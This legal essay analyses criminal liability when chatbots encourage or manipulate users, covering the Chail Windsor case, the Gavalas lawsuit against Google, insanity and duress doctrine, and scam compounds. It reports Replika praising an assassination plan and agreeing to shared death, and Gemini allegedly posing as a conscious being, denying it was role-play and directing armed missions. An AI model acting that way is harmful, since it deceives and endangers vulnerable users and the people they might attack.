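Some of the chatbot's replies encouraged him. When he told it on December 5 that he was an assassin, it replied "I'm impressed", as Krook recounts. On December 17 he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it answered "That's very wise", according to Newsio. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. He booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day.

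But other replies discouraged Chail from dying. On December 11, when he wrote that he would probably die, the chatbot answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. When he told it on Christmas Eve that he would die the next day, it replied that it would never let that happen, but then agreed that they would be united in death.

At 8:06 on Christmas morning, Chail sent his sister and about thirty other people a video in which he said he was going to assassinate the Queen. Minutes later, a police officer saw him walking through the private part of the castle grounds. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off. He said he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the crossbow when the officer told him to.

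Two months later he told detectives that he had already changed his mind by then, because he remembered being told earlier in the month that his purpose was to live. This account was convenient for him, and he would have had to change his mind within about four minutes of sending the video. But it matches the December 11 message, and the judge accepted that this was why he gave up.

### Whether the chatbot was a cause

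Hilliard did not find that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail committed the crime, although Krook writes that he did. The misreading is easy to make, since the entry on Sarai in the BBC's live coverage (Durbin, Mackintosh and White, 2023) was headed "How an AI chatbot 'girlfriend' encouraged Chail". Two of the three psychiatrists thought the chatbot might have had that effect. Dr Brown thought that Chail, being lonely and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and Professor Blackwood thought that its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. The judge recorded both opinions without adopting either. Krook also places the arrest at Buckingham Palace, but it was at Windsor.

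The chatbot wasn't the source of the plan, because Chail had been working on it for most of a year and already owned the crossbow when he started using the chatbot. But the chatbot may have affected whether and when he carried out the plan. The best evidence of that is the exchange on December 22, although the judge didn't say whether Chail bought the train ticket before or after it. Chail also told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivation. By Chail's account, one message also ended the crime, and anyone who counts the others as causes has to count that one too.

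### If a person had sent the messages

A human in Sarai's place could not have escaped liability by arguing that Chail would have gone to Windsor anyway. English law doesn't require an accomplice's encouragement to have made a difference, as *Regina v Calhaem* (1985) established.

Very few words are needed to encourage a crime. LCCSA's *R v Giannetto* (1996), a case summary from a London solicitors' association, concerns a murder in which prosecutors weren't sure if the defendant had killed the victim or encouraged someone else to. Krook takes a well-known example from the case, in which A tells B that he intends to kill B's wife and B encourages the murder by answering "oh goody". The chatbot's reply to Chail, "That's very wise", is at least as encouraging.

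Prosecutors would also have to prove that the person meant to encourage the crime, as Hughes and Toulson held in *Jogee*. This could be difficult, because Chail described himself as a "Sikh Sith assassin", after the villains in *Star Wars*, and a stranger reading that online might well have thought it was a game. That would be harder to believe if the stranger had also heard that he was testing a product to hide his scent.

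If a person had sent the chatbot's messages, telling Chail that his purpose was to live would not have been enough to avoid liability. An accomplice has to withdraw clearly and in time, and eleven days after that message the chatbot reassured Chail about going early.

An accomplice to the Treason Act offense would have faced up to seven years, the same maximum as Chail. But encouraging someone to commit murder is also a crime under the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. So a friend who had sent Chail the same messages as Sarai, and meant them, could in theory have received a longer sentence than Chail, who went to the castle with a crossbow.

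American courts have also convicted people for what they said to someone vulnerable. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Her suicidal boyfriend had climbed out of a truck filling with carbon monoxide, and she told him over the phone to get back in. To convict her, the trial judge did have to find that her words caused his death.

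Replika's chatbot is not a person, so none of these rules applies to it. Its developer would also be hard to hold liable. As Just Security points out, it is difficult to show that the maker of a system with many lawful uses meant people to use it unlawfully.

### The psychiatric dispute

All three psychiatrists agreed that Chail had been depressed, or at least had depressive thoughts. They disagreed about whether he had been *psychotic*, meaning that he had lost contact with reality. Dr Hafferty and Dr Brown, who had each been in charge of his care at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic and was also autistic. Hafferty believed that psychosis and depression had "critically impaired" Chail's ability to control his actions. Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, diagnosed neither psychosis nor autism. He saw Chail as an isolated, naive young man looking for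 notoriety.

Much of the argument was about Sarai. Since childhood, Chail had seen and heard three men and a woman whom he described as angels, and he believed that the woman and the chatbot were the same. Blackwood called these figures pseudo-hallucinations, meaning that Chail knew they were unreal and could control them. Blackwood also argued that Chail could tell fantasy from reality, since he had wondered in the chat whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. The chatbot had replied, "I'm a robot through and through." Hafferty responded that Chail tested reality in this way but didn't accept the results, since he still believed that he and Sarai would be together after death.

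The judge mostly preferred the evidence of the two doctors who had treated Chail. He pointed out that Sarai disappeared only after Chail started taking antipsychotic drugs, and that the prospect of losing her distressed him. If Chail had controlled her, he could have brought her back whenever he liked.

But the judge also found that the illness came after the plan. Chail became psychotic in September 2021 at the earliest. When he first thought of killing the Queen, he was well enough to work, and his family had seen no cause for concern. The psychosis later became attached to ideas he already had. The idea of killing her "was not itself a product of mental illness", so his responsibility was "still significant".

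### How the nine years were made up

For each offense, the judge started with a figure that allowed for Chail's age, remorse and clean record. He then reduced it for Chail's mental disorder, and took a third off what was left for the guilty plea. Finally, he shortened two of the sentences to make the total proportionate. The figures in the table are in months.

| | Treason Act offense | Offensive weapon | Threats to kill |
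|---|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | 84 | 48 | 120 |
| After age, remorse and clean record | 80 | 42 | 96 |
| After mental disorder | 66 | 35 | 80 |
| After guilty plea | 44 | 23 | 53 |
| After adjusting the total | 44 | 16 | 48 |

The three sentences run consecutively and total nine years, with a further five years of supervision after release. The judge reduced each starting figure by about a sixth for mental disorder. The reduction was modest, even though the judge accepted that Chail was psychotic on the day, because the judge found that he had made the plan while he was sane.

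The judge did not reduce Chail's sentence for the chatbot's encouragement. At most, the chatbot helped him indirectly, as part of the evidence that he was ill. The judge gave particular weight to three signs of illness: Chail's belief that he could reach Sarai through the app, his sense of purpose, and his belief that he was, or was becoming, a Sith Lord called Darth Chailus. A sane defendant who had received the same messages would not have benefited in this way.

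The judge decided that Chail was too culpable for a hospital order, which would have meant treatment instead of a prison sentence. He was given a *hybrid order* under section 45A of the Mental Health Act 1983, which keeps him at Broadmoor until he is well enough to move to prison. His time in hospital counts toward his sentence. He must serve half of the first two sentences and then two-thirds of the third, or 62 months, before the Parole Board can release him.

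### Two tests of insanity

No court decided whether Chail was legally insane. In England, a finding of insanity leads to a special verdict of not guilty, and Chail gave up the chance of one by pleading guilty. The judge was deciding how far illness reduced his blame, which is a matter of degree. Fitness to plead is a separate question about a defendant's state of mind at the time of the court case, and doctors confirmed in late 2022 that Chail was fit.

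The English insanity test comes from the case of Daniel M'Naghten, who shot the prime minister's secretary in 1843. The defendant has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a disease of the mind left him unable to know what he was doing or to know that it was wrong. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Keal* (2022) that a defendant cannot rely on the second ground if he knew that the act was illegal or that ordinary people would think it wrong, even if he believed he had no choice.

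Chail would almost certainly have failed this test. He knew he was setting out to kill the Queen with a crossbow. He hid the plan from his family, apologized in the video, and wrote in his journal that trying to kill a 95-year-old woman showed he was still not a good person.

The M'Naghten judges also said that a defendant who is sane apart from a delusion should be judged as if the delusion were true. A man who kills because he imagines that the victim is about to kill him therefore has a defense, but a man who kills in revenge for an imaginary injury does not. Chail's motive was revenge, so he would have had no defense on this approach even if he really had been a Sith Lord and his chatbot girlfriend had been an angel.

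The Model Penal Code's test, in section 4.01, is more generous. It excuses a defendant who, because of mental disease or defect, lacked "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that the conduct was wrong (or criminal, if the legislature chooses that wording) or to conform to the law. A defendant who knew that an act was wrong can therefore still be excused if illness took away most of his self-control. Hafferty's evidence would have given Chail an arguable case on that second ground, though prosecutors would have pointed to his months of careful preparation and his ability to stop.

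Many American courts don't use the second part. Congress removed it from federal law in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. Federal defendants must now prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence. Kansas allows evidence of mental illness mainly to show that a defendant lacked mens rea. Jurors can also be hard to persuade. *Lindsay Clancy’s holdout juror shows ongoing skepticism of the ‘insanity defense’* (Levenson, 2026) describes a triple-murder trial in which a single juror held out.

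### Delusions that a chatbot feeds

Both tests require a mental disease, and neither depends on where the delusion came from. The defendant's beliefs matter most. Suppose a man with psychosis kills his neighbor after weeks of talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything he said.

If he thought the neighbor was a robot, he didn't know he was killing a person, and he has a good defense under either test.

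If he thought the neighbor was about to murder him, he should also have a defense, but in England it would probably be insanity rather than self-defense. In *R v Oye* (2013), a man attacked police officers he took for evil spirits. The Court of Appeal held that his delusions could not make the force he used reasonable, and substituted a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. A recruit who honestly believes a planner's lie about an attack may go free under *Williams (Gladstone)*, but if the belief is a psychotic delusion, a judge can send the recruit to a hospital.

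If he knew that killing the neighbor was murder, but thought that an angel wanted it done and was speaking to him through the chatbot, he would fail the English test. He might pass in some American states. In *People v. Schmidt* (1915), New York's highest court suggested that someone who kills on what she believes is God's command may not know that the act is wrong, even if she knows that it is illegal, and some other states have followed that decision. Chail himself could not easily have used this rule, because he told Dr Brown that his angels had encouraged him but had never told him to assassinate the Queen.

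English courts refuse to excuse people for psychosis brought on by voluntary drug-taking, and a prosecutor might argue that the man similarly brought the illness on himself by spending all day with a chatbot. The comparison is weak, because drug users generally know that drugs can affect their minds, while few people expect that from a conversation. But if the man had no mental disease, and the chatbot had simply persuaded or manipulated him, neither test would help him.

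### Later prosecutions

An American judge has since ruled on a killing by a man whose delusions developed during heavy chatbot use. In February 2025 Samuel Whittemore killed his wife with a fire poker at his parents' home in Maine and attacked his mother. That October, Justice Michaela Murphy found him not criminally responsible. A state psychologist testified that Whittemore was bipolar and in a manic episode, and had been talking to ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day (Bangor Daily News, 2025). She thought his AI use and stress at work had together made him unstable. A defense psychologist testified that he thought robots were taking over the world and that his wife had become part machine.

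Maine uses only the first part of the Model Penal Code test, whether the defendant could appreciate that his conduct was wrong. A man who thinks his wife is turning into a machine has a much stronger claim under that test than Chail would have had. The Maine defendant's illness excused him, and ChatGPT came into the case as one explanation of how he became ill. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1491* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that ChatGPT told him to be violent. He went to a state psychiatric hospital, where he will stay until he is no longer a danger.

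Brett Dadig, who stalked 11 women, most of whom he had met at gyms around Pittsburgh, is closer to a defendant who blames the chatbot. He called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". According to Court Watch, prosecutors alleged in the December 2025 indictment that it had encouraged him to keep making his abusive podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women. Prosecutors presented this as part of their account of what he did. His lawyer relied on mental illness instead, telling the court that Dadig had bipolar disorder and had been in the hospital three times that fall.

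Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). TribLive reported that sentencing guidelines called for 41 to 51 months. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that in October the judge gave him nearly four years and called his behavior "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable". That is within the guideline range, so neither his illness nor anything ChatGPT told him seems to have reduced his sentence much.

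A Florida case began when OpenAI alerted the FBI to a man's conversations with ChatGPT. Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, reports that Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst, used the chatbot to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of his ex-girlfriend. Zhou pleaded guilty in what Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, describes as a stalking case, and received eight years of probation.

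## The Gemini missions near Miami airport and whether manipulation excuses

The insanity tests help only defendants with a mental disease or defect, and Jonathan Gavalas had no history of one, according to his family's lawyer, Jay Edelson. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on October 2, 2025. Five months later his father sued Google, alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, had sent Gavalas on armed "missions" near Miami International Airport and then encouraged him to end his life. The suit seeks damages, and no criminal court will decide whether Gavalas committed an offense. If he had lived, or found the truck he was waiting for, a court might have had to decide whether a chatbot's manipulation excused him.

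### The complaint and Google's reply

The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* sets out the allegations. Gavalas, who worked in his father's debt relief business, was going through a divorce and facing a domestic violence charge. In August 2025 he started using Gemini for help with shopping, travel and video games. He soon moved to its voice feature and then to a $250-a-month subscription, and the chatbot took on a persona he hadn't asked for, calling him its husband and king. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, it convinced him that it was a conscious superintelligence and that he had to lead a war to free it. It also allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service.

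Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* dates the first mission to September 29. The chatbot sent Gavalas to a storage center in Doral, near the airport, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that was to become its body. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* that he went there in tactical gear, armed with knives. He was to stage a "catastrophic accident", and Court Watch describes a plan to kill the driver and any other witnesses. No truck came, and on October 1 the chatbot sent him back for a medical mannequin it said was in Room 313. He took his knives and tried to get in, but that mission failed too, and he died the next day.

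Google says the conversation was fantasy role-play, and that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint quotes an exchange in which he asked whether they were role-playing and the chatbot answered no. Both accounts could be accurate, since he and Gemini exchanged messages for seven weeks and the complaint doesn't include full transcripts. The complaint also says that no self-harm detection was triggered (Fortune, 2026), yet that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. The family's lawyers presumably mean that nobody acted on the flags.

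On May 15, 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's outputs can't properly be the subject of product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). The family answered that Gemini's outputs are not speech and that the First Amendment doesn't protect a dangerous product just because it imitates human language (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). In July Google replied that nobody can base such a claim on words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) notes that a judge had already rejected a free-speech defense from another chatbot company, Character.AI, which later agreed to settle several lawsuits.

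The motion to dismiss became ready for a decision when Google filed its reply in July. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so even a ruling for the family would not establish what happened in Doral.

### Two trips as attempted crimes

If the police had stopped Gavalas outside the storage center on September 29, prosecutors would have considered *attempt* first, because he hadn't hurt anyone. Attempt requires an intention to commit a crime and enough conduct toward committing it.

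His own messages would be the best evidence of what he intended. Prosecutors would have a strong case if he had written that he was ready to kill the driver. But if he had only read the chatbot's instructions and driven south, his lawyer could argue that he went to see whether the robot was real. The published extracts are mostly the chatbot's messages, so they provide little evidence of his intention.

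Courts disagree about how much conduct is enough:

- Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, the defendant must take a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates his purpose. Lying in wait can qualify, and so can scouting the place. Federal courts use a similar test. In *United States v. Jackson* (1977), a group of men drove to a Brooklyn bank with guns, put the robbery off for a week, and came back, when the FBI arrested them. They never started the robbery, but a federal appeals court upheld convictions for two attempts, one for each trip.
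- New York's highest court took a narrower view in *People v. Rizzo* (1927). Four men, two of them armed, drove around looking for a messenger with a payroll and never found him. The court reversed Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery, because men who are still looking for their victim haven't come close enough to robbing him.
- English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man went into a school's toilets, and his rucksack contained a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil.

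Gavalas would probably be guilty of attempt under the Model Penal Code, if he had the intention, but not in England, where prosecutors would have had to bring a weapons charge instead. Florida's statute requires "any act toward the commission" of the offense, and its standard jury instruction requires only an act that went beyond thinking or talking. A 90-minute drive with knives seems to meet that test. But Florida's instruction on attempted murder also requires that the act would have killed the victim if nobody had prevented it and the defendant hadn't failed. That requirement is hard to apply to a man waiting for a truck, so attempted armed robbery would be an easier charge.

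It wouldn't matter to an attempt charge that the robot didn't exist. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket is guilty of attempted theft, because most courts judge an attempt on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. But the Model Penal Code lets a judge reduce or dismiss a charge if the attempt was so unlikely to succeed that neither the conduct nor the defendant was a danger to the public, as when someone tries to kill a person by sticking pins in a doll. Gavalas was more dangerous than that, because the companies and places in the chatbot's story were real, and any truck that turned in at the wrong moment might have looked like the one he was expecting.

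He couldn't have used going home as a defense, either. Florida accepts abandonment as a defense only if it is complete and voluntary, and he seems to have left because the truck didn't arrive. He returned two days later, and trying to enter Room 313 to take someone else's property would be attempted burglary.

The family's complaint would help a prosecutor on nearly every point. Money 105.5's *Lawsuit* quotes the complaint's claim that only the truck's absence stopped the attack. The family's lawyers had good reason to present the attack as imminent, because that makes Gemini look more dangerous. A lawyer defending Gavalas on a charge of attempt would have argued that it was not imminent.

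### If the truck had come

A chatbot may already have contributed to a killing of this kind. O'Brien describes a suit by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her. The suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. The son also died, so no criminal court will consider his responsibility.

If a truck had arrived in Doral and Gavalas had killed the driver, prosecutors could have charged him with first-degree murder. Under Florida's felony murder rule, they could have done so even if he had meant only to rob the driver and the death had been an accident.

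Pointing out that the plan was Gemini's would not have helped him. McHugh describes how James Perry killed three people in 1993 after following at least 20 instructions from a manual for hired killers. A court sentenced Perry to death, but the sentence was later changed to life in prison.

Gavalas also would not have been mistaken about the act itself, because he would have known he was killing a human being. His best argument would have been that he was rescuing someone. Florida allows deadly force if a person reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent an imminent forcible felony, and kidnapping is one. Gavalas allegedly believed that the truck held, or would soon hold, a conscious being in captivity. A jury would probably not have found that belief reasonable. Even if it had, kidnapping law protects persons, and an AI is not one. Believing that Gemini was conscious was a mistake of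 fact, but believing that the law lets people kill to free a conscious machine is a mistake of law, which is no defense. Killing the witnesses also would not have freed anyone.

Duress fits the allegations poorly, because the chatbot seems to have offered Gavalas love and a mission rather than threatened to hurt him if he refused. Edelson told McHugh that what ChatGPT did to another user, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, was "essentially more like coercion". Adam Kunz, who studies cults and coercion, told her that coercion in law requires intent, which AI cannot have at this point. But a man forced at gunpoint to drive a getaway car is just as frightened if the gunman is joking, so Kunz's point matters more to the liability of an AI or its maker than to the excuse of the person it influences.

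The remaining defense is insanity. A first episode of psychosis can count as a mental disease, and Gavalas's alleged beliefs were strange enough for psychiatrists to take that possibility seriously. But a plan to destroy the evidence suggests that he knew the attack was wrong. If the psychiatrists had found him sane, he could have argued only that the chatbot had changed what he believed, what he wanted and whom he loved.

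### The trial of Patricia Hearst

The best-known defendant to make a similar argument was Patricia Hearst, the 19-year-old granddaughter of a newspaper magnate. On February 4, 1974, a small revolutionary group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped her from her apartment in Berkeley, California. Her captors kept her blindfolded in closets for weeks, threatened to kill her and sexually abused her. In early April she announced on tape that she had joined them. On April 15 she carried a rifle into a San Francisco bank and helped them rob it.

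At her trial in 1976, defense psychiatrists compared her to American prisoners of war whose captors in Korea and China had put them through "thought reform". But federal law had no brainwashing defense, so her lawyer, F. Lee Bailey, had to use this evidence to support a defense of duress, arguing that she took part because she feared the group would kill her.

The two arguments conflict, because a captive who robs a bank out of fear hasn't been converted. Prosecutors also had evidence from a month after the robbery, when Hearst was alone in a van outside a Los Angeles store and staff caught two members of the group after one of them shoplifted. She could have driven away, but she opened fire on the store to help them escape. Her decision to shoot is hard to explain by an immediate threat, but easier if her captors had changed her.

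The jury convicted her, and she received seven years. President Carter commuted the sentence in 1979, after she had served about 22 months, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

### Delgado and Dressler

Two years after the trial, the law professor Richard Delgado proposed the defense that Hearst had lacked. A victim of coercive persuasion may know that a crime is wrong and commit it enthusiastically, so neither insanity nor duress fits her case. Delgado argued that the guilty mind is nevertheless not really hers, because her captors created it for their own purposes, and that the law should attribute it to them.

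Joshua Dressler, a scholar of criminal law, replied in the same journal in 1979. He argued that mens rea is about what a defendant intended at the time, regardless of where the intention came from. Nobody chooses the influences that form their character. If a court excuses Hearst because other people gave her the values she acted on, it has no good reason to convict a man who learned violence from his father or a gang. Dressler thought such excuses would lead to a legal system based on determinism, in which nobody could be held responsible for anything.

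Delgado partly answers this by arguing that captors who spend weeks breaking down an adult's personality do something sudden, deliberate and extreme, which juries can distinguish from a bad childhood. But his argument explains the captors' guilt more clearly than the captive's innocence.

Delgado's theory works even less well for a recruit whom an AI has manipulated. He would transfer the guilty mind from the captive to the captor, but in law an AI has no guilty mind, so unless a human user was behind the AI, there is nobody to transfer it to. Gavalas also wasn't a captive. He lived at home, went to work with his father and paid for the subscription.

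### A drugged intent

In *R v Kingston* (1994), the House of Lords considered a defendant who formed a criminal intention because someone had secretly drugged him. Kingston was sexually attracted to boys. A man named Penn, who wanted to blackmail him, invited him to a flat where Penn had drugged a 15-year-old boy. Kingston abused the boy while Penn recorded it. Kingston said Penn had drugged his coffee too, and that he wouldn't have abused the boy otherwise.

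The Court of Appeal quashed Kingston's conviction, reasoning that a man is not to blame for an intention he formed only because someone had secretly drugged him. The House of Lords restored it. Lord Mustill accepted that the drug might have removed Kingston's inhibitions, but held that Kingston had still intended to do what he did, which was all the mens rea the offense required. He also declined to create a new defense. He thought that defendants could easily make false claims about spiked drinks, and that experts would have to guess how a defendant would have behaved without the drug. The judge could take the drug into account when sentencing.

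The result is much the same under the Model Penal Code. Involuntary intoxication is a defense only if it impairs the defendant as severely as the insanity defense requires, so a drug that merely makes temptation harder to resist is not enough.

Kingston already had the desire that Penn exploited, but the Lords asked only whether he had the intention. Their reasoning would therefore also apply if a chatbot created a new desire. It would be odd for English law to convict a man whom someone had secretly drugged but acquit one who had spent months in a conversation he could have ended.

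### Professor Plum

The dispute between Delgado and Dressler has a close counterpart in philosophy. Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), imagines that Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons, and tells the story in four ways:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain by radio and make him reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly.
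3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. Nobody manipulated Plum, but the laws of nature and events before his birth made it inevitable that he would reason selfishly and kill White.

In each case, Plum wants to kill White, approves of wanting to, and could have responded to a good enough reason not to. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not to blame when the neuroscientists control his brain, and finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible. He concludes that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame for anything.

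Dressler refused to excuse Hearst because he thought the same reasoning would excuse everyone, which he considered absurd. Pereboom accepts that conclusion. He excuses everyone, manipulated or not, and would deal with dangerous people by something closer to quarantine than punishment. His argument is therefore of little use to a defense lawyer, who needs a reason to acquit the manipulated client that doesn't apply equally to every other defendant.

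Michael McKenna (2008) goes through the cases in the opposite order. An ordinary person in a deterministic world seems, or at least might be, responsible for a selfish killing. McKenna argues that if nothing important changes between the cases, the same is true of the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control. Many people find that hard to accept, but McKenna points out that Plum still has every ability that normally makes an adult responsible.

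John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe those abilities in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A responsible person acts through a process that recognizes reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and understandable way, and that would lead to a different action in at least some situations where there was enough reason for it. The process must also be the person's own, which depends on the person's history. If a surgeon secretly installs a new way of making decisions in someone, that person may not be responsible for the first action it produces.

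That condition would excuse the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control, but probably not most people whom a chatbot persuades. A chatbot influences people through claims, flattery and arguments, which they assess with the same judgment they use on everything else. If the claims are lies, the person may be reasoning normally from false information, and the law already has rules on mistakes of fact. Gavalas allegedly asked whether it was all a role-play, which suggests he could still see reasons to doubt it. Another user, after months of isolation, might be unable to take any evidence against the chatbot seriously. On Fischer and Ravizza's account that user may not be responsible, but a psychiatrist would probably also call them ill.

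### A sane adult, persuaded over months

A sane adult whom an AI persuades to commit a crime is therefore usually guilty. False beliefs instilled by the AI help the defendant only if they remove the mens rea or would, if true, have justified the act. Desires instilled by the AI don't help, as *Kingston* shows.

A new attachment to the person urging a crime doesn't excuse it either. In 1990 a New Hampshire teenager named Billy Flynn shot and killed Pamela Smart's husband. Smart, a school employee in her twenties, was having an affair with Flynn, who said she had threatened to leave him if he didn't do it. Flynn pleaded guilty to second-degree murder and spent about 25 years in prison. Smart, who wasn't there during the shooting, was sentenced to life without parole as an accomplice to first-degree murder.

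Manipulation can still reduce a sentence. Lee Boyd Malvo was 17 when he and John Allen Muhammad shot people at random around Washington in 2002. His lawyers argued that Muhammad, whom he treated as a father, had indoctrinated him so thoroughly that he was insane. A Virginia jury convicted Malvo of capital murder but chose life in prison over death. His age may have mattered as much as the indoctrination. A different jury convicted Muhammad, who was executed in 2009.

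Under Florida's sentencing statutes, a judge may give less than the usual minimum if the defendant acted under "the domination of another person", and capital juries can consider a similar factor. An AI is not a person, but both statutes allow other mitigating facts, so a defendant could still cite a chatbot's influence.

Some states go further for killings. Under section 210.3 of the Model Penal Code, murder becomes manslaughter if the killer acted under an "extreme mental or emotional disturbance" that has a reasonable explanation, judged from the viewpoint of someone in his situation as he believed it to be. Defendants don't have to be mentally ill to use this defense. But in *People v. Casassa* (1980), New York's highest court upheld the murder conviction of a man who became obsessed with a neighbor after a few dates and killed her when she rejected him. The trial judge accepted that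 he was disturbed, but thought the explanation was too peculiar to him to deserve mercy. A court might well reject the defense for the same reason if the killer were a man in love with a chatbot.

### Whether the law should change

The best argument for a new excuse starts from duress. The law may excuse a person who knowingly commits a crime under a death threat because he had no fair opportunity to do otherwise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought punishment was just only if the person had such an opportunity. An AI that talks to someone for hours every day, invents evidence, answers each doubt and turns him against his family might leave him less opportunity than a short threat would.

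An excuse for people manipulated by an AI would also be easier to prove than Lord Mustill feared in *Kingston*, because a chatbot leaves a record of every message, whereas nobody could test what was in Kingston's coffee. A legislature could limit the excuse to people whom an AI had deceived over a long period, who hadn't thought of the crime themselves, and who had no earlier inclination toward it. It could also make the excuse partial, reducing murder to manslaughter. That would matter most where murder carries a mandatory life sentence, as in England, because a judge there can shorten the minimum term but can't impose a lesser sentence.

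The best argument against excusing manipulated people starts from the fact that someone threatened with a gun can't make the gunman go away, while a sane adult manipulated through an app can close it, ask a friend or call the police. If he knows that killing is wrong and nobody is forcing him to do it, the law can reasonably expect him to refuse, and his victim is entitled to expect it too.

The chat record can also be unreliable. A man who already wanted to kill his neighbor could spend weeks steering a chatbot into urging him on, then present its messages as the reason he did it. This would be easy with a chatbot that tends to agree with its users. A court would need his whole chat history, including deleted messages and any other accounts, to tell whether the chatbot had persuaded him or he had steered it.

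These objections seem decisive against a complete defense. They are weaker against a partial one, because the killer would still be convicted of manslaughter and could receive a long sentence. But a legislature could not easily restrict even a partial excuse to people manipulated by AI. A recruit who has spent months under the influence of a cult leader or a lover is no less manipulated than one who has spent months with a chatbot. Flynn would have had a reasonable claim to the same excuse.

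## Forced work in scam compounds and the defense of duress

A sane adult who is talked into a crime is usually guilty, but one who acts under a threat of violence may have an excuse. In Southeast Asia, criminal groups use such threats to make people defraud strangers online. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries. Many live in guarded compounds, about three quarters of which are in the Mekong region. According to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, a later UN report found people from at least 80 countries and territories and estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88 billion and $114 billion in 2025.

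### How the compounds recruit and hold people

About three quarters of the 19 survivors OHCHR surveyed got their job offer from or through someone they trusted, such as a roommate, a friend from the same village or a sister. The jobs sounded ordinary, and some recruiters held several rounds of interviews and gave typing tests. Criminals have also used AI to search social media for people with money problems.

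Once the workers arrived, managers usually took their passports and often their phones. One Thai worker had to bring in $9,500 a day or face fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. A Sri Lankan survivor said that managers kept people who missed their targets in tanks of water for hours. Managers also invented debts. The journal Global China Pulse describes a man called George who went to Laos for an IT job and learned on arrival that he supposedly owed the company $2,500. Some managers said they were paying the police, so complaining seemed pointless.

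Managers also made some victims harm their fellow workers. They ordered a Bangladeshi man to beat others and told another worker that he could leave if he recruited two people to take his place.

Some workers weren't deceived about the job. A UN report of April 2025 described the workforce as a mixture of trafficked victims and "complicit individuals", according to Asia Sentinel's *Transnational Crime Steals Billions in Southeast Asia*. OHCHR interviewed a man from Myanmar who was unemployed and in hiding after he joined a protest movement. He took a job in a compound knowing that it involved scams because he saw no other option. But most people who expected to commit fraud didn't foresee that managers would lock them in and torture them.

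Governments have often treated people who leave the compounds as suspects. Survivors described being arrested, held for months in immigration detention and fined for overstaying their visas, and some faced prosecution when they got home. In Morocco, by contrast, a court sentenced a recruiter to five years in prison in November 2025 for luring young Moroccans to a compound in Myanmar, according to The Star's *Moroccan court sentences man accused of trafficking people to scam compound* (2025).

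Prapas Kittiloes and Nanthaphan Yaemmanat returned to Thailand from a compound in Myanmar in November 2023 and found that police had warrants for their arrest. Officials had already identified Nanthaphan as a trafficking victim in a preliminary screening. Both men spent about a year and a half in prison without bail. On July 15, 2025, a court in Chiang Rai acquitted them and six others, according to HaRDstories' *Thai court rules eight defendants were trafficking victims, not criminals*. The judges found that scammers had subjected the eight to "duress" and that the defendants couldn't make their own decisions, so they were not participants in the criminal organization. An English or American court would more likely have held that they took part but might have an excuse.

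### What duress requires

The current English rules on duress come mainly from the House of Lords' decision in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). Hasan had worked as a driver for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said that her boyfriend, Sullivan, who had boasted to him of several murders, ambushed him outside his home and threatened to harm him and his family unless he robbed a client's safe. He said a second man, who claimed to have a gun, drove him to the house and waited nearby while he broke in. A jury convicted Hasan of aggravated burglary. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but the House of Lords restored it and tightened the defense.

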